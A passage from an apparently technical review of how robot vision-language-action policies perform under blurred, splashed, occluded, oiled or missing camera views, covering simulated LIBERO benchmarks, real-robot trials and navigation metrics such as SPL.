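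The same study measured action errors on replayed clean episodes by comparing each new plan with the unexecuted part of the previous one. The median mismatch rose from 0.172 to 0.442 when corruption began and stayed high afterwards. Because these figures combine all five corruptions, they do not show whether the corruptions that cause the largest action errors also cause the most failures. The effect of duration seems to differ greatly between corruptions. With motion blur, the success rate was 63.5% when the blur cleared and 63.0% when it stayed. With Gaussian blur, it was 48.5% when the blur cleared and 25.0% when it stayed. A record of the gripper's path after the Gaussian blur cleared would show whether the failed episodes were already unrecoverable, for instance because the robot had dropped the object, or whether the robot kept drifting even with a clear view.

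## Simulated manipulation under blur, splashes and occlusion

The SmolVLA experiments tested one policy under a few corruptions. Three benchmarks built on LIBERO each test many policies under the same conditions, which is necessary to find out which corruptions do the most damage and whether different policies fail in the same way. The benchmarks share tasks and some policies, but they alter the images so differently that π0.5 scores 0% under strong blur in one and about 90% on a mixture of blurs and fog in another.

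### LIBERO-MOR's corruptions in physical terms

LIBERO-MOR, published in November 2026, comes closest to simulating a dirty lens because it includes splashes and masks of a set size. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs, running each for 200 episodes per setting across the 40 tasks. They applied 22 disturbances one at a time, each at three severities. Ten are visual, and the others change the instruction, the joint readings, the executed movements or the objects on the table. Including the clean runs, they ran 93,800 episodes.

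| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus (sigma of a Gaussian blur) | 0.5 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Motion blur (kernel size) | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Splash (share of image covered) | 5% | 17% | 36% |
| Occlusion (share of image covered) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Random noise (standard deviation, as a share of the brightness range) | 1% | 3% | 5% |

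Sigma is the standard deviation of the blur's weights. A uniform blur circle with a diameter of four sigma has the same spread as a Gaussian, so the three defocus settings correspond to blur circles of about 2, 7 and 16 pixels. If the image is 224 pixels wide and comes from the camera in the earlier worked example, these circles would be about 4, 13 and 30 mm wide on a mug 30 cm away. The mildest setting is slightly weaker than the 2.5-pixel blur of a mug close to the gripper when the camera is focused at half a metre. The strongest exceeds the 11-pixel blur that occurs when autofocus locks onto dirt on the lens protector. As in ImageNet-C, the blur is the same at every distance.

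The occlusions in LIBERO-MOR are large, and even the mildest mask covers 10% of the image. In the worked example, a 3 mm spot of mud on the protector dims only about 1% of the image. A spot on that protector would have to be about 1.5 cm across to cover 10%.

### Blur divides the policies and occlusion harms them all

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the seven policies. The last three columns are for severities 1, 2 and 3.

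| Policy | Clean | Mildest noise | Defocus | Splash | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 / 27.0 / 0.0 | 70.5 / 66.0 / 53.5 | 62.0 / 45.0 / 21.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 69.0 / 69.5 / 55.5 | 63.5 / 56.0 / 49.5 | 52.0 / 42.0 / 19.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.0 / 47.0 | 58.5 / 55.0 / 55.0 | 57.0 / 41.5 / 20.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 / 37.0 / 1.5 | 52.0 / 38.5 / 26.0 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 |
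| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 | 52.5 / 2.0 / 1.0 | 39.0 / 20.0 / 9.5 | 28.0 / 18.0 / 8.0 |

At the strongest defocus, π0.5 fails all 200 episodes, while TBD-VLA, a policy that outputs movements as discrete tokens, completes 55.5%. But π0.5 has the highest success rate of the five policies at every level of occlusion, and it beats TBD-VLA at every level of splash. The better choice therefore depends on whether a robot's camera is more likely to lose focus or get splashed, which a single robustness score would not show.

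Motion blur produces a similar split. With the 15-pixel kernel, TBD-VLA completes 64.5% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 completes 53%, but OpenVLA-OFT completes 2% and π0.5 only 0.5%. UniVLA falls to 4% with the 5-pixel kernel and to 5% under heavy JPEG compression, which barely affects TBD-VLA. Blur and compression both remove fine detail, so UniVLA seems to rely on detail that TBD-VLA doesn't need. These results don't isolate the cause, because the policies differ in their encoders, training and image preprocessing.

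Occlusion is the most harmful of all 22 disturbances. Under occlusion, the seven policies retain between 23% and 44% of their clean success rates, averaged over the three severities, with a mean of 33%. At severity 2, five of the seven do worse with a fifth of the image masked than with defocus. CogACT is an extreme case, succeeding 67.5% of the time under defocus and 23.5% under the mask. Laugros and colleagues found that defocus harmed their image classifier more than occlusion did, although their masks were smaller.

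Splashes lower success rates less than masks of nearly the same size. With 36% of the image splashed, π0.5 completes 53.5% of episodes, but with 40% masked it completes 21.5%. For GR00T-N1.7, the figures are 55% and 20.5%. The small difference in coverage is unlikely to explain such large gaps. A splash of water or juice may let some of the scene through, and separate drops leave clear areas between them, whereas a polygon mask hides one whole region. This fits the measurements through contaminated glass, where water droplets harmed segmentation much less than mud did.

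With 200 episodes per setting, small differences within a row mean little. GR00T-N1.7's drop from 58.5% to 55% under splashes, for example, could easily be due to chance. A result of 0 out of 200 is more informative, because a policy with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 200 episodes less than 2% of the time.

### The unexplained drop under almost invisible noise

The mildest noise changes a typical pixel by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, but it lowers π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74%. That drop is about seven standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA lose between 22 and 31 points under the same noise.

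The policies could be extremely sensitive to noise, but then stronger noise should do much more harm. Noise five times as strong lowers π0.5's success only to 70%, and TBD-VLA's does not fall at all. The drop also looks much the same for disturbances that have nothing to do with image quality. At their mildest settings, π0.5 completes:

- 74% of episodes with slightly altered lighting;
- 76% with slightly noisy joint readings;
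- 73% with 1% noise added to its movements;
- 71% with a few words of the instruction replaced by synonyms.

π0.5 succeeded about a quarter less often under each of these perturbations. It would be a strange coincidence if each one separately caused such a similar drop, so it is more likely that the perturbed runs also differ from the clean runs in some other way.

The time limit is one possible explanation. A quarter of the episodes belong to LIBERO-Long, the suite most affected by a limit of 220 steps instead of the original 600. If nearly all of these episodes ran out of time in the perturbed runs but not in the clean ones, success under mild perturbations would peak near 75%, close to what π0.5 achieves.

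But Chen and colleagues report using the same time limit throughout, and another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. π0.5's success rate rises from 75.5% to 82% to 93% with one, three and five irrelevant objects on the table. A rate of 93% means 186 successes in 200 episodes. Only 150 of those episodes come from the other three suites, so at least 36 of the 50 LIBERO-Long episodes must have succeeded. The time limit can therefore explain the pattern only if it did not apply equally to these runs. TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 also improve as the table gets more crowded, which is hard to explain as a real effect of clutter.

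Some of the result files for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are labeled with an older version of the test list, but that can't explain the drop either, because the other policies show the same drop and their files don't have the old label.

A simple control would be to run the perturbation software with its strength set to zero. If success stayed at 74%, the test setup would be causing the loss. Success rates for each suite under mild noise would show whether LIBERO-Long accounts for the loss.

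Until then, comparisons between perturbations are safer than absolute losses. Each of the 66 perturbed settings is measured against the same 200 clean episodes, so a problem with those episodes would distort every measured loss. Two perturbed runs probably share whatever sets them apart from the clean runs, so comparing them should largely cancel it out. The table uses the mildest noise as an alternative baseline.

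| Policy and corruption | Share of clean success kept | Share of mild-noise success kept |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 36% splash | 55% | 72% |
| π0.5, 40% occlusion | 22% | 29% |
| TBD-VLA, strongest defocus | 58% | 85% |

Changing the baseline doesn't change which corruption is worse for a given policy, but it does change the estimate of how much harm a splash does. The correction is imperfect because, if the hidden factor is a short time limit, it would put a greater penalty on corruptions that slow the robot than on those that make it miss, which would also distort comparisons between them.

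### Masked objects, missing views and old images

Unlike LIBERO-MOR, which places its masks without regard to what they cover, *LIBERO-VPro* (September 2026) covers specific things. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models (policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change). It uses the same 40 tasks, with ten trials per case and about 196,000 episodes in total.

Some masks hide 25% to 100% of the target object during different parts of the episode. Others hide the gripper or the places where it touches the object and where the object will land. Another test briefly blacks out the whole frame or fills it with noise. In the remaining tests, one camera's image is missing or out of date while the other camera works normally. The table gives the success rate for each test, averaged over its settings and rounded to a whole percentage.

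| Policy | Normal | Target masked | Gripper or contact area masked | Brief whole-frame loss | Scene view missing | Scene view stale | Wrist view missing | Wrist view stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 91 | 16 | 76 | 43 | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| π0 | 93 | 81 | 72 | 71 | 49 | 33 | 8 | 21 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 93 | 48 | 83 | 43 | 21 | 2 | 20 |
| FastWAM | 99 | 93 | 69 | 81 | 20 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
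| LingBot-VA | 97 | 85 | 70 | 68 | 41 | 56 | 1 | 13 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 93 | 69 | 86 | 1 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

π0.5 completes 93% of episodes when the object it has to pick up is partly or fully masked, probably because LIBERO's objects usually start in familiar places, so a policy can reach for a hidden bowl at a memorised position. Another of the benchmark's tests supports this explanation. When a different object occupies the target's usual position, π0.5's success rate falls to 22% and OpenVLA-OFT's to 4%. Distractors that merely share the target's colour or shape have little effect.

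Simulated tests with objects in fixed places may underestimate the harm from a stain that hides the target, because a policy that cannot see the object may still reach for its familiar position. In a kitchen, the mug could be anywhere on the counter, so the policy would have no familiar position to use. This limitation applies to all the occlusion results from LIBERO, including those of Chen and colleagues.

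Masking the gripper hurts performance more than masking the target. The masks follow objects through the image, so most of them resemble scene occlusion more than dirt on a lens. In a wrist camera's image, however, the gripper mask stays almost fixed, as a stain would. The result supports the earlier argument that a stain over the fingers is especially harmful, although the harm could come from the lost information, the unfamiliar patch, or both.

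Briefly losing the whole camera frame does less harm during the grasp than while the arm is reaching, carrying the object or preparing to put it down. By the time the fingers close, most of the positioning is probably over, and contact can correct some of the remaining error. Early interruptions affect OpenVLA-OFT more, while interruptions after the grasp affect π0 and LaWAM more.

The stale-image tests delay one camera by a fixed amount, freeze it or replay old images, so the policy receives a sharp image that is out of date. All three VLAs do worse with a stale scene view than with none. For π0.5, success is 21% with the stale view and 43% with the view missing. The three world-action models do worse with the view missing. The comparison is rough because each average combines several delays and ways of removing a view, but for the VLAs it suggests that a plausible, wrong image can be worse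 than an obviously missing one. A light smudge that shifts the apparent position of a handle could be harmful for the same reason.

### LIBERO-Plus and its current scores

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark with the most published results, but it covers dirt the least. It varies seven things, including camera position, lighting and the robot's starting pose. One category, called sensor noise, consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog and glass blur, which shifts pixels as textured glass would. Four of these five effects also appear in ImageNet-C. The category is relevant to defocus and, to a lesser extent, condensation. Despite its name, it includes no random pixel noise, and it also has no splashes or masks.

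Its settings go higher than LIBERO-MOR's. Gaussian blur ranges from a sigma of 1 pixel to 10, and motion blur from a radius of 5 pixels to 35. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved. That left 10,030, of which 1,601 belong to the noise category.

The first five rows below come from their original analysis, before this filtering. The other rows come from 2026. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues changed only the part of a VLA that outputs movements, and call the result MCF-Proto. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a new world-action model and compares it with π0.5, Cosmos Policy and others.

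| Policy | Clean | Noise category | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 12.2% | 15% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 27% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 51.4% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 79% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 84% |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7% | 84.0% | 86% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 89.7% | 93% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 92.7% | 94% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 96.4% | 98% |

Filtering changed the original policies' noise scores by less than five points, so it does not explain the improvement since 2025. ΔWAM has the highest noise score in these comparisons, 96.4%, which leaves little room for progress in this category.

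*ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8% across all seven categories, ahead of π0.5 at 85.7%. But ΔWAM's category scores average only 82.8% when weighted by the number of tasks Fei and colleagues list for each category. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, close to its published score. Unless ΔWAM's evaluation used a different mix of tasks, π0.5 is ahead overall. ΔWAM is weak on camera position (60.9%) and object layout (58.4%).

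π0.5's noise score is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-MOR, where the policy completes 27% of episodes at a sigma of 1.7 and none at 4. In LIBERO-Plus, it fails only 10.3% of the noise tasks. If Gaussian blur makes up about a fifth of these tasks, π0.5 must succeed in at least roughly half of the blurred ones, although their sigma goes up to 10.

The two benchmarks may use different versions of π0.5 or different image sizes, or LIBERO-Plus may leave the wrist image clean. A clean wrist image could explain why OpenVLA-OFT does much better in the noise category than its version with only a scene camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success fell almost to zero, but when they replaced only the scene camera's images, three policies still completed between 43% and 67% of episodes. A clean wrist view would therefore protect a policy from even the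 strongest blur in the other camera. However, OpenVLA-OFT's two versions also differ in their training, and a second view could help even if both were blurred.

For UniVLA, both benchmarks use the same released checkpoint, and they agree that blur is a serious weakness.

### Matching severity and duration across benchmarks

The three benchmarks overlap less than their names suggest.

| | LIBERO-MOR | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-VPro |
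|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Defocus and motion | Gaussian, motion, zoom and glass | None |
| Noise or haze | Random pixel noise | Fog | Brief whole-frame noise |
| Occlusion | Splashes and polygons covering a set share of the image | None | Masks on objects and gripper; missing views |
| Meaning of the levels | Three parameter settings | Five parameter settings, and separately five levels of difficulty | Mask size, timing and delay |
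| Usual score | One rate per severity | One rate for the whole category | Average over settings |

LIBERO-MOR's strongest defocus is severity 3, with a sigma of 4. LIBERO-Plus has five blur strengths that go up to 10, so its level 3 is only the middle of the range. LIBERO-Plus also gives each task a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on how many of four policies solve it. A task is at difficulty level 4 if only one of the four solved it, so this level does not directly measure the width of the blur.

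The same sigma can produce different amounts of blur in images of different resolutions. A sigma of 4 pixels blurs a 128-pixel-wide image as much as a sigma of 8 blurs a 256-pixel-wide image of the same scene. The amount of blur also depends on whether the software blurs the image before or after shrinking it for the policy. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting sigma as a fraction of the image's width and stating which cameras are blurred.

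Averaging results across corruptions is also a problem, because the score may look moderate even if one corruption makes the robot useless.

How long the perturbations last is also hard to compare, although the gripper model showed that it matters whether an error persists. For LIBERO-MOR, the duration of each perturbation and the inputs it affects are given in an accompanying data file, not in the paper. The random seeds for its polygons suggest that each episode has one fixed mask, but do not prove it. The description of LIBERO-Plus's noise category specifies the strengths of the corruptions, but not whether random choices, such as the direction of motion blur, stay fixed. LIBERO-VPro's whole-frame losses are deliberately brief, and its object masks can appear or disappear around the grasp.

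*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) makes the distinction explicit. It has 22 changes that are in place before the episode begins and 20 that start during it, and tests 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks. One pair of changes concerns occlusion. It appears to mean objects in the scene rather than dirt on the lens, but it allows a rough comparison of lasting and later-starting obstructions. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates are:

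| Policy | Clean | Occlusion from the start | Occlusion begins during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 92.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 66.3% | 95.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 89.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% |

Three of the four policies do much worse when the obstruction is there from the start, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera almost always fails. The two kinds of occlusion may also differ in size and position, so duration may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a test in which the obstruction begins partway through an episode could make a policy look far safer than it would be if the lens were dirty from the start.

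## Real robots with oiled lenses, covered lenses and lost views

The simulated benchmarks use software to edit finished images. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put oil on a real camera lens and also tried a plastic cover. They tested software noise and blur on the same robot, so their results allow a rough check of whether synthetic tests predict physical ones.

### Oil and plastic on an Astribot S1

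The Astribot S1 has two arms, a camera on its head and a camera on each wrist. Fu and colleagues fixed its base and torso in place, so the policies controlled only the arms and grippers. Operators with virtual-reality equipment recorded demonstrations of four tasks:

- picking up and placing five different objects (1,000 demonstrations);
- throwing a basketball, as a test of handling small objects (500);
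- pouring water (500);
- packing a doll into a box and closing the lid (200).

Three policies attempted each task ten times per setting. π0.5 had been pretrained on a large amount of robot data. VLA-Adapter, which is much smaller, learned only from these demonstrations. StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with a redesigned module between the image encoder and the language model.

The table converts the reported losses into success rates, in percent. The blur and noise figures are averages over three severities, so each is based on 30 trials per task instead of 10.

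| Task | Policy | Clean | Oil | Plastic cover | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | π0.5 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 83 | 37 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 80 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 13 |
| | StableVLA | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Throw basketball | π0.5 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 47 | 20 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 23 |
| Pour water | π0.5 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
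| | VLA-Adapter | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| | StableVLA | 40 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 17 |
| Pack doll | π0.5 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 47 | 17 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 50 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| All four | π0.5 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 20.8 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 57.5 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 7.5 |
| | StableVLA | 60.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

Fu and colleagues write only that they obstructed "the camera lens", which could mean the head camera, one wrist camera or all three in turn. This matters because a robot with oil on its head camera still has two clear close-up views, and in the WidowX trials described earlier, losing the wrist view did far more harm than losing the scene view. Their results show that a real smear can cause failures. However, they do not report how much of the image the oil affected or how much light the plastic let through, so another team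 could not reproduce the same smear.

The paper's abstract describes StableVLA as surpassing π0.5 under physical corruption, and StableVLA did lose a smaller share of its success rate. With oil or the cover, it retained 81% of its clean success rate, compared with 70% for π0.5 and 48% for VLA-Adapter. But π0.5 had a higher clean success rate and still completed more of the physically corrupted trials, 46 out of 80 against StableVLA's 39, so these results give no reason to replace π0.5 if the goal is to complete the most tasks with a dirty lens.

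### Noise was a poor guide and blur a better one

In pick-and-place, π0.5's success rate fell by 10 percentage points with oil, 30 with the cover, 16.7 with blur and 63.3 with noise. Noise also lowered success far more than oil or the cover did on the other tasks. π0.5 had the highest overall success rate under oil, the cover and blur, but StableVLA had the highest under noise.

Blur came much closer to the effect of the plastic cover, with each policy's average success rate over the four tasks within five points of its rate with the cover. This may be because oil and plastic can soften edges over a whole region, as blur does. Noise gives every pixel its own random error, which no film on a lens would produce.

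The close match is partly luck, though, because it depends on the severities chosen. Fu and colleagues used levels 3 to 5 for blur but 2 to 4 for noise, after stronger noise had made all the baseline policies fail badly in preliminary tests. A milder range of blur would probably have matched the oil instead. The software may also have corrupted the images from all three cameras, while the oil was on only one. That would have made the synthetic tests harder for a reason unrelated to the type of corruption.

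Simulated results were a worse guide than software corruption on the real robot. In the same paper's LIBERO tests, π0.5 averaged 27% under defocus at severities 3 to 5 and about 90% under Gaussian noise at severities 3 and 4. On the Astribot, it did better under blur (57%) than under noise (21%). Simulated spatter lowered π0.5's success by less than one point, but real oil lowered it by 20 points. The tasks, cameras and training data all differ between the two settings, so the cause is unclear.

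### What ten trials can establish

Seven successes in ten trials is a success rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. A policy with a true success rate anywhere in that range could plausibly produce the same result. The interval is calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples.

The intervals for π0.5 in pick-and-place overlap heavily, at 72–100% on clean images, 60–98% with oil and 40–89% with the cover. If the cover had no effect and the three failures fell at random among the ten clean and ten covered trials, all three would be in the covered trials about one time in ten.

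Across the four tasks combined, π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 40 clean trials and 21 of 40 with the cover, a loss of 30 points with an interval of roughly 11 to 49. With oil, the loss was 20 points, with an interval of about 1 to 39. The cover almost certainly caused failures and the oil probably did, but the size of either effect is very uncertain. The gap between noise and the cover is too large to be chance. The apparent agreement between blur and the cover is much weaker evidence, because a real difference of up to about 20 points could go unnoticed with this many trials.

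These intervals also depend on the trials being independent. If an experimenter smears a lens once and runs ten trials, the result applies only to that smear, and a thumbprint a centimetre to the left might have a different effect. More trials with the same smear would not fix this. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take roughly 300 trials per condition, preferably spread over many separate applications of oil.

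### When another camera can take over

A clean camera can make up for a dirty one only if it shows what the policy needs at that moment and the policy has learned to use that camera's view. The results of two wrist-camera studies seem to conflict on how often this happens, mainly because the studies measure different things.

*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested policies on seven simulated LIBERO tasks. Each policy received one fixed view and one wrist view. After training, Jiang and colleagues replaced every wrist image with a black one and left the fixed view and the arm's state readings unchanged. The success rate fell by 56.2 percentage points (90% credible interval 43.7 to 65.7).

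In another test, the wrist image stayed sharp but showed the target object 10 cm from its true position. Performance fell by 33.3 points, although the fixed camera still showed the object in the right place. The policies had trained with many different textures and lighting conditions, but this evidently did not stop them from relying on the wrist camera for position.

*StereoPolicy* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from removing the wrist cameras in ToolHang, a simulated task of hanging up a tool. Its policy gets depth information from pairs of neighbouring cameras, much as people do from two eyes. Without the wrist cameras, its success rate fell from 96% to 94%, while that of a policy using ordinary single images fell from 90% to 86%. DP3, which builds a cloud of 3D points from its cameras, had the largest loss, from 76% to 62%.

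Retraining is the most likely reason for the gap. Jiang and colleagues blacked out the view of a policy that was already trained, and they describe the black image as outside its training distribution. Han and colleagues probably trained separate policies without the wrist cameras, although they do not say so explicitly. They report the best score reached during training for each setting, and in a different test where they kept the trained policy fixed, they state that they did.

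Let S_all be the success rate with every camera, S_masked the rate when a camera goes black after training, and S_retrained the rate of a policy trained without that camera. Then:

S_all − S_masked = (S_all − S_retrained) + (S_retrained − S_masked)

The first bracket is the value of information that only the missing camera provides. The second is the harm from giving a policy an input it never learned to handle. Jiang and colleagues measured the whole left-hand side, and Han and colleagues apparently measured only the first bracket. The two studies used different tasks and policies, so it would be wrong to subtract one's number from the other's. Retraining Jiang and colleagues' policies without a wrist camera would show how their 56.2 points divide between the two brackets.

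Masking is the closer comparison for a robot whose wrist lens gets splashed during a job, because nobody retrains a policy mid-task. The retrained figure is more useful for planning, since it suggests that a robot could carry a backup policy that ignores the wrist camera and lose only a few points on a task like ToolHang, provided something triggers the switch. That estimate is rough because the scores were already close to 100% and the two-point loss is smaller than the variation between training runs.

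Cameras that work as a pair may not be backups for each other. Han and colleagues also ran their policy with the left image in place of the right one, which removed the second viewpoint. With 100 demonstrations, success on ToolHang fell from 94% to 62%. The two external cameras were only 6 cm apart and saw nearly the same scene, but the policy used the small differences between their images to judge depth. A smudge on one camera could remove this depth information even if the other still shows the whole tool.

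### Practising with the cameras off

Another approach is to withhold camera images during some of the policy's training. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. Their policy receives three kinds of input, or modalities: a written instruction, images from three cameras, and the electric currents in the arm motors, which reflect contact with objects.

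The policy's network assigns attention weights to pieces of its input, called tokens. Shikada and colleagues add up the weights for each modality m and divide by the total, which gives a share p_m. They treat this share as an estimate of how much the policy depends on that modality. A training step then works as follows:

1. For each example, with probability ρ, blank every token of the modality that had the largest share in the previous step.
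2. Predict the actions and calculate the new shares.
3. Adjust the network to reduce L = L_task − λ · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_m log p_m and λ = 0.001.

L_task is the ordinary error in the predicted actions. H is the entropy of the three shares and is highest when they are equal, so the extra term rewards balance. The probability ρ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 after 60,000 of the 300,000 training steps, and returns to zero over the last 60,000, so the policy finishes training with complete inputs. While dropout was active, the blanked modality was vision in 51% of steps and motor current in 45%. By the end, vision's share was 37%.

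The real trials used CobotMagic, a two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task. In the vision-loss trials, software blanked all three cameras together for a random 10% of the action chunks. The table gives successes out of five.

| Task | Ordinary training, normal | Ordinary training, vision loss | Targeted dropout, normal | Targeted dropout, vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
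| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

If the policies were equally good under vision loss, a gap of 15 to 2 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The unchanged total of 15 is less reliable. When the cameras were failing, successes at pulling out the plug rose from three to five, presumably by luck, which offset small losses on two other tasks. With targeted dropout, the robot also never closed the zipper, even when the cameras worked. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may hurt precise grasping, but their data are not enough to show whether it does.

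Sudden jumps in the robot's commands may explain why losing the images for one chunk in ten ruins so many attempts. When a chunk predicted without images arrived, the ordinary policy's commands jumped about three times as much as usual, and the researchers saw the arms jerk. One jerk can knock an object away, and the object will still be out of place when the images return. With targeted dropout, the average jump was a little over half as large.

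A comparison policy that dropped modalities at random succeeded in only four of 30 normal trials. It also lacked the entropy term, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of targeted dropping from that of the entropy term.

This test is better evidence about a loose camera cable than about a dirty lens. Dirt can stay on a lens, but the outages in this test were brief. After a blanked chunk, the next one had a 90% chance of normal images, and Shikada and colleagues did not test lasting loss. The policy had also been trained with the same blanking operation. A smear gives the network tokens that look like information but may be wrong, and this training does not prepare it to discount them.

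### Moving the camera to recover the view

A robot that can move its camera can also look around whatever blocks its view. In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a separate arm that holds its only camera. In their five simulated two-handed tasks, the software places a thin box between the camera and an object the robot needs to see. The box stays fixed in the room, so moving the camera can restore the view. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations per task, usually moving the camera first and then continuing the work.

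Luo and colleagues measure the effect of the camera's movement by calculating the visibility gain. Let V be the share of the target's pixels that the box leaves uncovered. At each of the 60 control steps after the box appears, they calculate V from the camera's actual position and subtract the value V would have had if the camera had stayed still. The gain is the average of these differences. Both views use the same state of the scene, so the target moving into view does not by itself raise the gain.

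The table gives average success rates in percent. The visibility gain, in percentage points, comes from the trials with boxes at unexpected times.

| Policy | No box | Box at demonstrated stages | Boxes at unexpected times | Visibility gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 19.1 |
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 34.4 |
| ManiFlow | 45.7 | 60.7 | 15.0 | 28.6 |
| A-FAR | 50.0 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 34.8 |

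A-FAR, Luo and colleagues' own policy, recovered almost the same amount of visibility as π0.5 but completed five times as many episodes. In block stacking, A-FAR gained 33.5 points of visibility, but no policy ever completed the task under unexpected boxes. A policy that sees the object again must still work out where it is from a new viewpoint. When A-FAR received 3D positions relative to the moving camera instead of the robot's fixed base, its visibility gain barely changed, but its success rate without a box fell from 52% to 29%.

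Every policy also did worse with no box than with boxes at the demonstrated stages. All the demonstrations contained boxes, so an unobstructed view was unfamiliar. A policy trained only with dirty lenses could likewise do worse once someone cleans them.

In real-robot trials of three tasks, a person held an obstacle in front of the camera. A-FAR succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with the obstacle and 20 of 30 without it, while π0.5 succeeded in 13 with it and 18 without it. All the policies could move the camera, so the trials don't show how much the obstacle would have reduced success with a fixed camera.

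Seeing past a stain on the lens takes a different movement from seeing past a box. A camera can move sideways to see past a box while keeping the object in the middle of the picture, but a stain in the middle of the lens would then hide the object from every position. The camera has to turn slightly away from the object, as in the earlier mug example, and practice with boxes wouldn't teach a policy to do this. A separate camera arm could at least make this turn during a grasp, since it can turn without moving the gripper. Researchers could test the idea on Luo and colleagues' equipment by putting a small sticker on the lens and collecting some demonstrations of people working around it.

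## Navigation with dirty, defocused or blocked cameras

A robot driving through a flat needs less precision than an arm reaching for a mug. An error of a few millimetres can make a gripper miss the handle, but most navigation tests count an episode as a success if the robot stops within 0.2 to 3 metres of its goal. The driving robot also turns often, so a doorway hidden behind a stain on the lens may soon come into view.

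Other features of navigation make a dirty lens more harmful. A route can take hundreds of actions, which leaves more chances for a wrong turn. The robot may also have to recognise a corridor it has already visited, and a stain could make different corridors look more alike by adding the same pattern to every view.

Many navigation systems also build a map, often a grid of floor squares marked as free or blocked. If the software mistakes a smear for an object one metre ahead, every step forward can add another false obstacle to the map, because the smear moves with the camera. The robot may plan detours around these obstacles even after someone wipes the lens, unless later views correct the map.

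### Measuring detours

The success rate does not show whether a robot took a sensible route. Navigation researchers therefore also report success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(lᵢ, pᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. Suppose three episodes each have a shortest route of 6 metres. The robot travels 6 metres in the first and 8 metres in the second, and fails the third. The scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, so SPL is 58%, while the success rate is 67%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives 0.875, the average efficiency of the successful routes.

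### RobustNav

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic test of indoor navigation with corrupted cameras. It used two tasks in simulated flats. In PointNav, the robot has to stop within 0.2 metres of a set of coordinates, and a position sensor and compass continuously show where the goal lies. In ObjectNav, it has to find an object such as a television or a mug without those sensors, and stop within 1 metre with the object in view. At each step the robot can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or end the episode, and in ObjectNav it can also tilt its view. An episode lasts at most 300 steps.

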